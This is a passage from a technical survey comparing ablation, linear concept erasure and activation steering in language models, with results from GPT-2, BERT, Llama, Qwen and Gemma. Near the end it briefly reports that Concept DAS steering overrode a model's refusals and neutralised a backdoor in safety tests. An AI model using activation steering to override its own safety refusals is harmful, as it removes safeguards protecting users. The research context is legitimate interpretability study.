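The loss here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the model's original ones. All four replacements destroy the same information, but replacing with zero gives a loss about 50 times as large as replacing with the best constant. Zero is ten times as far to the plural side as any natural value, so the model gives "open" a probability close to 1.

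In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) use "deletion" for the removal of information and "spoofing" for the insertion of misleading information. A spoofed value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict the rest of the state in a way that never occurred in training. Their method, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that gives the lowest loss. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because the loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any loss above this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

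In GPT-2 Small, when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP raised the loss only 11% as much as replacing its output with zero, 18% as much as using values from random inputs and 33% as much as using the mean. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods thus came from the choice of replacement.

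A fifth option is to replace the component's value with its value on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information, in this case the same sentence with random names. This is an interchange intervention with a deliberately uninformative source. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to this method's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation also doesn't need matched prompts, which are hard to construct for many tasks.

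Optimal ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. If every test sentence had a singular subject, the best constant in the example would be 11, and ablating the component would cause no loss. Mean ablation has the same weakness, so the test inputs must vary in whatever the component is supposed to represent.

### Erasing one variable

Zeroing a component removes everything it carries, whereas concept erasure is meant to remove a single variable from a state that also holds others. INLP does this by projecting out one probe direction after another, while RLACE chooses all its directions together. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a two-player game. A linear classifier is trained to predict the variable, and a projection that may remove only a fixed number of dimensions is trained to prevent this.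 Training alternates between the two until the classifier does no better than guessing, or as close to that as the limit on dimensions allows.

LEACE needs no such training, because a formula gives the smallest affine change that makes all the class means equal:

ĥ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean state, W is a matrix that rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening), and W⁺ reverses it. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled states vary with the variable. For a variable with two values, and states that vary in every direction, the formula simplifies to

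ĥ = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and c lists the covariance of each entry with the variable.

An example from the appendix of *LEACE* shows why the rescaling matters. Let the first coordinate be the tense (1 for past, −1 for non-past), and let the second be the tense plus the number (1 for singular, −1 for plural). All four combinations are equally common. Only the second coordinate varies with number, so c = (0, 1), and the formula subtracts the difference between the two coordinates from the second one:

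| Sentence | Original state | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, singular | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Past, plural | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Non-past, singular | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Non-past, plural | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods remove grammatical number completely, but LEACE rebuilds the second coordinate from the first, which cuts the average squared change from 2 to 1. A later layer that reads tense from the second coordinate would still get the right sign.

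Of the three methods, only LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy with a small edit to BERT's states for short biographies, although RLACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times as fast as RLACE. Neither method guarantees that nonlinear classifiers will fail, so a network's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still be able to use the information that linear classifiers can't detect.

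### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to test whether BERT relies on a property that a probe can detect. The paper removed the property from the last layer with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. One control removes the same number of random directions, to check whether losing that much information of any kind does the same damage. A second control gives the model the correct label as an extra input and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the removed information was probably the property itself and not something correlated with it.

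The following results are for sentences in which BERT could see the word that it had to predict. The first column covers broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb:

| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Directions removed, out of 768 | 264 | 36 |
| Probe accuracy before removal | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Word accuracy, original | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Word accuracy, random directions removed | 89.7% | 93.8% |
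| Word accuracy, property removed | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| Word accuracy, property removed and label returned | 97.3% | 97.0% |

BERT's last layer seems to need the part of speech but not the start of a phrase, although a probe could detect both. Elazar and colleagues suggest earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. The recovery to 97.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because retraining with the extra label improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

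The controls also show that one test failed. INLP had to project out 738 of the 768 directions to remove a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 12%, so the loss of the property explains little of the drop.

The choice of eraser can also change the conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on single layers of BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. If the smaller edit is more accurate, a researcher who used only INLP would have located the influence of part of speech in the wrong part of the network.

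LEACE is also precise enough to apply at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from recovering the erased property from other positions. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. A less precise projection raised the loss to 3.24, so it would have exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech.

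Even LEACE may do more than remove information. In Pythia-6.9B, it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens from their frequencies alone. A model that had only lost information could in principle fall back on those frequencies, so the loss above 2.66 looks like the result of spoofing.

### Is there a state without number?

When an edit changes "boy" to plural, the researcher can compare the result with the model's state for "The boys with the keys". Canby and colleagues argue that an erased state has no natural counterpart to compare with, because no English noun has its grammatical number "nullified". They suggest this is why removals scored poorly in their tests. Their validation probes had been trained only on natural states, so the probes might give arbitrary results for erased ones. In BERT's last layer, the removal method INLP did score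 much lower than AlterRep, which makes counterfactual edits with the same classifiers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because INLP scored higher than AlterRep in all three Pythia models.

A value from a random input avoids the problem in one sense, because the network produced it. But that value is singular or plural, so inserting it is a counterfactual edit that sets grammatical number at random. In the example with 70% singular subjects, the edit would leave the number unchanged 58% of the time. It removes number only in the sense that, over many runs, the inserted value is unrelated to the sentence. The inserted value can also conflict with other parts of the state that still encode the original number.

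The mean is constant, but it may be a value that the network never produces. For example, the mean of the seven days of the week lies near the centre of the ring they form in Llama's states. For some variables, though, certain inputs don't determine the value. Before the verb, "the sheep" could be one animal or several, and "The doctor said that" doesn't specify the doctor's gender. A researcher could average the states for such inputs and use the result as a natural reference. The argument is therefore strongest for variables whose value is determined by every familiar input, such as a well-known city's country.

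Li and Janson use ablation to ask how well a model could do if a component's output did not depend on the input. They can measure this with the best constant output even if no sentence produces it, so their definition doesn't require a natural reference. The lack of a natural reference matters more for a claim that an edited state "encodes no number", because anyone making that claim has to say what such a state should look like.

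### When other parts take over

Ablation can also make an important component look useless. Suppose two components each add 4 to a plural reading, and later layers need a total of only 4 to choose "open". Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. Removing the first also has no effect if the second normally adds nothing but makes up any shortfall. Similar compensation occurred in one Othello-GPT example, where the next layer undid an edit to the board.

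Ablating one SAE feature may not remove the property it represents, because an SAE can split a property over several features and the model can recover the same information from another token. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses steering rather than ablation to study the SAE features with which Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character and the roles it is assigned, such as a teacher or a talking dog. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had associated with it, whereas adding the feature's direction had a visible effect.

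This is good evidence that single-feature ablation can miss a feature's effects, but an ablation that finds no effect may also be correct. A strong push along a direction can produce a behaviour that the feature doesn't normally cause. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them, respectively, had effects consistent enough to pass the filter used for real features. Most of these effects fitted no coherent category, and none brought out the assistant character, which supports the more specific findings.

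Counterfactual edits don't automatically solve the problem of redundancy. In the example with two components, setting only the first to −4 gives a total of 0, which is neither singular nor plural. Editing the residual stream after both components have written to it would change the whole total, but so would erasing at that point. With either method, it is most important to cover every copy that later layers can read.

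### Damage to correlated variables

An eraser may remove directions that carry more than the intended variable. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when a probe could reach 100% accuracy using the right feature alone. This happens because training also favours a wide margin between the classifier's boundary and the nearest examples.

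Suppose the first coordinate encodes profession and the second encodes gender. Most states are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few are (−1, 3) or (1, −3). The sign of the second coordinate always gives the gender, with a margin of 1. But a probe along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 is also always right and has a margin of 1.41, so training pushes the probe toward the diagonal. Projecting out the diagonal turns both common states into (0, 0), and a classifier that used only profession can no longer tell them apart. Amnesic probing would then wrongly suggest that this classifier relied on gender.

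Kumar and colleagues confirmed the effect with classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted variable. In one task, the classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the variable to remove was the presence of words like "never". Whenever this variable was correlated with the right answer, repeated INLP steps reduced accuracy to chance. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early was not safe either, because on artificial text the classifier depended more on the unwanted variable after some INLP steps than at the start. Each projection had mixed features of that variable with features needed for the task.

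Canby and colleagues reply that earlier critiques, including the one by Kumar and colleagues, tested only linear removal, and only to see whether a model could be retrained to use the variable, whereas causal probing concerns what an existing model already uses. The point about linear removal is mostly fair, although Kumar and colleagues also criticised adversarial training. The retraining objection is unfair, because Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments and put the version with retraining in an appendix. However, those classifiers were trained for one narrow task, so the size of the damage may differ in a general language model.

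Editing has the same problem as removal. Reflecting (1, 1) along the diagonal gives (−1, −1), which changes both gender and profession. The problem comes from the probe's direction, so it affects any method that uses that direction. Elazar and colleagues' second control could reveal it, because returning the gender label restores the lost information about profession only to the extent that the two are correlated.

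### Erasure that protects another variable

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement to LEACE. Their method, SPLICE, must remove the covariance between the states and the unwanted variable z, and preserve their covariance with a chosen variable y:

PΣ_hz = 0 and PΣ_hy = Σ_hy

SPLICE multiplies the centred states by a matrix P. Of all the matrices that satisfy both conditions, it uses the one that changes the states least. The SPLICE paper proves that the protection makes no difference if a linear classifier is then retrained without regularisation, because the classifier can undo any difference between methods that erase the same directions. The protection does matter when the model is frozen, as it usually is in interpretability.

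They tested it on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", in which a Llama model chooses between "he" and "she". The aim was to remove gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". The numbers below show how much the odds of "he" multiply when the stereotype score or the factual score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence:

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
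|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Holstege and colleagues count the larger factual influence as a success, which it may be if the goal is a fairer model. But a selective intervention should leave that influence unchanged, and LEACE came closer to this in both Llama 2 models. Preserving a covariance in the state evidently doesn't preserve the variable's effect on the output. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where many interpretability experiments intervene.

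Correlation between the removed and protected variables limits how much any such method can protect. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, under such correlation, the goal of removing a variable from the states as a whole conflicts with the goal of removing it among inputs that share the same value of the protected variable.

The conflict is easy to see in Canby and colleagues' sentences, where the nearby noun is plural for 29% of plural subjects and 14% of singular ones. Suppose an eraser makes the subject's number undetectable to a linear probe among sentences with the same kind of noun. All sentences with a plural noun then have the mean m_p, whatever the subject, and those with a singular noun have the mean m_s. The overall difference between plural and singular subjects is

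(0.29 m_p + 0.71 m_s) − (0.14 m_p + 0.86 m_s) = 0.15 (m_p − m_s)

To make this zero as well, the eraser would have to set m_p equal to m_s, which removes all linear information about the noun.

He et al. therefore propose TC-LEACE, which removes the differences only within each group. They tested it on chest X-rays, aiming to remove information about the presence of a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, a probe for the tube did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis, yet it could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE restored most of the accuracy that linear classifiers for the diagnosis had lost under LEACE, and left little more information about the tube within each diagnosis than LEACE did. For interpretability, removing differences within groups is closer to the aim of changing one variable while keeping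 the others the same. But a probe that ignores the groups could still predict the subject's number from the noun, which would wrongly suggest that the erasure was incomplete.

### Where ablation is the better tool

A counterfactual edit requires a variable and a new value for it. Ablation requires neither, which makes it the natural test for a circuit, a small set of connections that is supposed to be enough for a task. A researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model still gives its usual answers. Researchers could not run this test with edits, because they would have to supply a counterfactual value for each of the thousands of other connections.

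The replacement value also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson compared a hand-made circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 Small with circuits found by an automatic search. When they ablated the rest of the model with means, random inputs or matched prompts, the search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the hand-made one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. The hand-made circuit may have been nearly right, and the other ablations may have penalised it for spoofing by the parts outside it.

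Ablation is also useful for finding where a network retrieves a fact. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore the original output of a few layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. The corruption is usually random noise, but Li and Janson instead used an optimal constant, trained to make recovery as large as possible. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. The training may explain part of that difference, but it can't explain why the constant gave a lower average recovery than noise (1.7% compared with 7.0%) for windows centred on layers 15 to 23. The sharper contrast between layers suggests where to try an edit from Paris to Rome, even before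 researchers know which directions represent the city.

In studies of grammar, ablation suits hypotheses about the path information takes through a model or about a property with many values. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its opener tested whether small transformers match brackets through that link, without requiring an alternative value. Similarly, a single intervention that erases part of speech can test whether BERT needs that property. Counterfactual edits would require a separate test for each change from one part of speech to another, and most of those changes would make the sentence ungrammatical.

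## How do counterfactual edits compare with activation steering?

Activation steering targets a behaviour, while counterfactual editing and ablation target a variable. To steer a model, a researcher adds a direction to its state and checks whether it now refuses a request, writes more formally or mentions a particular topic more often. A counterfactual edit can use the same direction and arithmetic, but it is meant to produce the state the model would have had if the variable had taken another value.

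### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe contrasts two sets of prompts. To steer towards formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used 50 pairs of prompts that differ in how formal they are. They averaged the difference between the model's states for the two prompts in each pair:

v = average of (h_formal − h_informal)

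During generation, the steered state is

ĥ = h + αv

where α is the strength. This v is the difference between two class means, as in the mean shift, but steering adds it to every state.

The result depends heavily on which states go into the average. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only the text and the token positions from which they took the states. For an emoji-heavy style, the text was an instruction to use emojis plus a question, the same with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. They covered 20 targets, including concepts, personas, refusal and nonsense. A success had to show the target behaviour and still be readable. The table gives success rates at the best combination of layer and strength, averaged over several ways of turning the states into a vector:

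| Source text | Token position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 34% | 51% | 59% |
| Instruction and question | Average of all | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all | 23% | 53% | 52% |
| Answer only | Last | 8% | 24% | 33% |
| Answer only | Average of all | 12% | 19% | 28% |

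Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works more through what the model is about to do than through what the text already contains. In their tests, steering vectors taken from answers full of emojis were poor at producing emojis. Vectors taken from the state just before the answer worked best on average, though not in Qwen. Counterfactual edits can also depend on where a direction is taken from, as Hao and Linzen's directions for grammatical number failed in BERT's last layers when they came from the wrong position.

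A function vector, a method from 2023, comes from attention heads instead of whole states. Shih and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. Write prompts with ten worked examples, such as "dog" followed by "perro", and then a new word to translate.
2. Make a shuffled version of each prompt that has the same words but wrong pairs.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts and insert each head's average output from the correct ones. Keep the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer.
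4. Average the outputs of these heads at the last token over 45 correct prompts and add them together.

### Choosing the strength

Steering has no visible effect if its strength is too low, and it ruins the text if the strength is too high. The best value is hard to calculate in advance, because the effect may not grow in proportion to the strength. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found substantial nonlinear effects on the output even when intervening on single neurons. Researchers therefore try a range of strengths and keep the one that gives the best behaviour.

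*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a steered model can follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". A language model rates the text 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. A fluent text that follows the instruction but includes the concept awkwardly might get 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. A text that is all about apple trees but ignores the instruction scores 0. The benchmark uses five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to test it.

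This procedure never checks what the steered state encodes. For edits, by contrast, Canby and colleagues recommend choosing the strength with validation probes.

### When adding a vector is the same as setting a value

Let w be a direction of length 1, let r = w·h be the state's current reading along it, and let t be the intended reading. Steering and setting then differ only in the size of the step:

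| Operation | Edited state | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | h + αw | r + α |
| Set | h + (t − r)w | t |

Steering and the counterfactual edit give the same result when α = t − r. A fixed α can meet this condition for every input only if all the states start with the same reading, r. An experiment that uses only sentences with singular subjects comes close to meeting it if their readings are similar.

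Some methods that researchers call steering set a value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, fix one SAE feature at a chosen value α, turn the features back into a state, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This changes the state by (α − f)d, where f is the feature's original value and d is its direction, so a state whose feature is already at α stays the same. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe other methods that adjust the strength at each token so that the reading along the steering vector is the same at every token.

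Steering methods that set a feature to a target value use the same arithmetic as a counterfactual edit, but the value need not be one that occurs naturally. Jørgensen and Hansen tried target values from 100 to 575 and kept the one that gave the best-rated text. For a counterfactual edit, they would have used a value the feature takes on ordinary texts about the concept, and checked that other variables stayed the same.

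### Steering the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues compared the two approaches on the quaternion task. When they edited the hidden bit in a 16-dimensional subspace (the register), the model continued from the edited state in 80% of cases. For steering, they built a function vector for the same bit from five attention heads and added or subtracted eight times this vector, depending on the intended value. The next bit was as intended in 64.3% of new examples.

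The function vector and the register edit have similar effects on the output, but the function vector changed the state 2.19 times as much, and only 5.7 to 13.4% of its energy (its squared length) lay in the register. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering did not succeed by writing directly into the register.

Most of the function vector lies outside the register, but the part inside may still matter. A random vector would have only 0.4% of its energy in 16 of 3,584 dimensions. The median cosine similarity between the changes made by the function vector and the register edit was 0.254, so the function vector moved the state about 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times as far along the edit's direction as the edit did. If the two values of the bit were at 2 and −2, this would move a state from 2 to about −0.2, just past the midpoint. The function vector may therefore work partly by flipping the same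 bit, while also making a lot of unneeded change. Removing its component in the register and testing it again would show how much that component contributes.

### Steering translation and verb tense

Word tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues asked the weaker question of whether steering recreates the state the model has when it does the task normally. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they chose a layer and strength at which steering worked well, then tested it on 64 new shuffled prompts.

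They measured how much each intervention raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. The reference effect, which counts as 1, came from replacing the last token's state with the state from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Since this includes the last layer, it in effect gives the model the prediction it would have made from the correct examples. The other interventions changed only the chosen layer:

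| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| This prompt's natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

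"Natural size" is the distance between the states for the shuffled and correct prompts. The effective function vectors were 77 times this size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The last four directions have the same length as the full-strength vector, so they test whether its direction matters.

In Llama, the choice of vector clearly mattered, because only the right function vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, three other directions worked about as well as the right one, including one built for a different task. This may be because the right and wrong answers were both past-tense verbs. Adding a large vector could then help by weakening the influence of the shuffled examples, without adding any information about tense.

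The correct prompt's state may have had almost no effect because the model had not yet worked out the task at the layers where Shih and colleagues added the function vector (blocks 7 and 8). The heads that supply the vector are in later layers. The explanation fits a second experiment, in which they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it later. The task-specific effect survived only if they waited until at least block 22 in Qwen or 18 in Llama. The vector may remain in the residual stream until it reaches layers that respond to it. It would still be unnaturally large, because the effective strengths were 15 and 10 times the heads' own average output.

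Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vectors represent "the correct answer" abstractly. They gave the two possible answers arbitrary labels and then switched the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the label assignment in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%. The steering effect did not switch with the labels, and part of it stayed tied to the same label.

The study covers one task and one layer in each model, both chosen because steering worked there, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may come from the tasks. Replacing only the last token's state also can't detect a task representation spread over earlier tokens. Still, the results show that a steering vector can be very effective without resembling the change the model itself makes.

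### Many vectors, one behaviour

Even a vector of natural size would leave a second ambiguity. For small changes, adding αv to the state changes the scores of the possible next tokens by about αJv, where the matrix J says how each score responds to each entry of the state. If J has a null space, one can add any vector v₀ from it without changing the result:

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour can't single out one steering vector, because infinitely many others steer equally well.

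In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding a random perpendicular direction to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness hardly changed how strongly classifiers detected each trait in the generated text. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the study's 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference.

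The outputs were not the same, however. A separate test measured how far the scores for the next token moved. In Llama, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the scores 54 to 84% as much as steering did. In Qwen, it moved them 85 to 105% as much. These perpendicular vectors were therefore not in the null space, although they had little effect on the trait.

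As further evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that adding a perpendicular direction to the vector changed the scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the vector with a random one. But two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if the model responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to this. Only Llama's, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that the model responds less to the perpendicular directions.

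A comparison of two ways to build the vector is also hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the usual vector and the main direction of variation had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of a main direction of variation is arbitrary, and would presumably determine whether the vector pushes towards the trait or away from it. Perhaps neither vector changed the classifier's score much, although Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction.

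The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these experiments. It shows that a model doesn't necessarily represent formality along v just because adding v makes the text more formal. Researchers could still find such a direction with other evidence, for example by checking how natural states vary along it.

A swap is more informative here because it uses a direction both to read how the source differs from the base and to write that difference. Adding a null-space part to the direction doesn't change what the swap writes, but it generally changes what the swap reads. The swap's effect usually changes as a result, although it can stay the same, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

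### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who only wants a model to behave a certain way can prompt it instead of steering it. When the AxBench benchmark appeared in January 2025, prompting was the most effective method on it. Steering vectors and SAE features also did worse than fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Later methods have reduced both gaps.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the training objective. Most trained vectors make the model more likely to produce a given response that contains the concept. Their method, RePS, instead uses pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. When the vector v is added, the response with the concept should become the more likely of the two. When the state's positive component along v is removed, the other response should. The removal is

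ĥ = h − ReLU(h·v) v/|v|²

so the same vector serves for both steering and ablation. RePS also gives more weight to responses that the model would normally find unlikely, and it varies the strength during training. In Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it did better than the earlier training objectives and came much closer to prompting.

Steering with SAE features has also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. In Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had done on AxBench, but still less well than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. The new labels were probably easier, since prompting also did better with them.

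### Concept DAS

*DAS* and steering meet in a method that learns a swap but uses it to control open-ended text. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026) introduced it as Concept DAS. The base input b might be a question about evening habits, and the source input c the same question with an instruction to mention coffee. With a single direction w of length 1, the swap is

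ĥ = h_b + (w·h_c − w·h_b)w

This is the same swap as in one-dimensional DAS, and only the training objective differs. Instead of making a given answer as likely as possible, Concept DAS makes the edited run's probabilities match those the model produces when it reads the instruction. For a response y of n tokens that mentions coffee, this part of the loss is

loss = (1/n) Σ JS(p(next token | b, y so far, edited state), p(next token | c, y so far))

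where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Once the probabilities match, a stronger effect makes the loss worse. This fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that directions trained with this loss have close to the natural effect. Swapping in the other direction suppresses the concept, and the readings in the data supply the strength, which reduces the need to search for it.

On AxBench, Concept DAS does not always outperform methods trained on preferences, such as RePS, but it may benefit more from larger models. In two safety tests, it overrode a model's refusals and neutralised a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) while preserving the model's general abilities.

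Yuntai Bao's method is less suited to finding variables inside a computation, as Bao explains. Suppose the right answer is C in a question with options A to D, and F in a source question with options E to H. Copying the answer's position from the source question should make the model choose B, the second option. But the loss compares the edited run with the source run, where B isn't an option and has a very low probability, so training gets almost no useful signal. Muratore and Mathis's method avoids this by matching the probabilities of positions instead of letters.

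Bao (2026), in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, tested the limitation on MIB's tasks in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives IIA in per cent as an average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Variable | Concept DAS | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colour questions | 89 (95) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 93 (97) | 88 (94) | 63 (100) |
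| Position of the answer, colour questions | 63 (77) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 42 (61) | 76 (88) | 43 (74) |
| Carry in addition | 27 (31) | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |

Concept DAS did well on the answer letter, which is the output, but on the position of the answer in science questions it did no better than copying the whole state. A swap trained only to match outputs can therefore have the form of a counterfactual edit but mainly steer the model.

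### Steering some tokens more than others

An instruction in the prompt also changes the model's states. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change by giving the model the same response twice, once after a plain prompt and once after a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. At each token, they subtracted the first state from the second. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so neither adding the same vector at every token nor making the reading the same at every token imitates an instruction well.

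They therefore let the state determine the strength:

ĥ = h + α ReLU(u·h + c) z

Here z is the steering vector, and u and c are the weights of a small linear probe. At tokens where u·h + c is negative, the state doesn't change. One version of the training makes the steered states in the chosen layer and all later ones as similar as possible to the states under the instruction. Another version only makes the desired response more likely, without matching the states. This can work better for traits that don't fit a single direction.

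The first version gives steering a target state, which steering usually lacks. Whole-state patching copies the same difference between the two runs, with the plain prompt as the base and the instruction as the source. The method learns to predict this difference without a source run. But the target includes everything the instruction changes, so a good match doesn't mean that only the intended trait has changed.

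On three benchmarks, Heyman and Vandeputte's method did better than existing forms of activation steering, especially among coherent texts. It also compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering personas, so prompting is no longer clearly the best method on AxBench, though it was in early 2025. Prompting is still the simplest, because their method must be trained for each trait on responses that the model produced with a prompt. The training can leave out responses in which the prompt failed, which may help the method do better than prompting.

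### Traits without a list of values

Steering has an advantage when a property has no definite value to write into the representation. Grammatical number has two values, and a researcher can say which verb form should follow each, but formality comes in degrees, and a request for a more formal email has many good answers. To make a counterfactual edit to formality, a researcher would need states labelled with a particular degree of formality and a way to tell what else should stay the same. Steering needs only examples of more and less formal text, and the researcher can adjust the strength until the result is right.

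Steering also suits long texts. Changing "boy" to "boys" affects a sentence at identifiable positions, but a cheerful tone affects word choice throughout a response. There is no single token at which to write "cheerful" and no program that predicts the resulting text, so judging the whole response is a reasonable test of success, as long as the judge also checks that the text is fluent and does what the user asked.

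For this purpose, an unnatural state is a problem only if it damages the model's behaviour, perhaps on inputs that nobody tested. Steering can be useful where prompting fails. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to keep models from mentioning a concept, even under adversarial prompts. These prompts often defeated a written instruction, but the models with the intervention resisted them.
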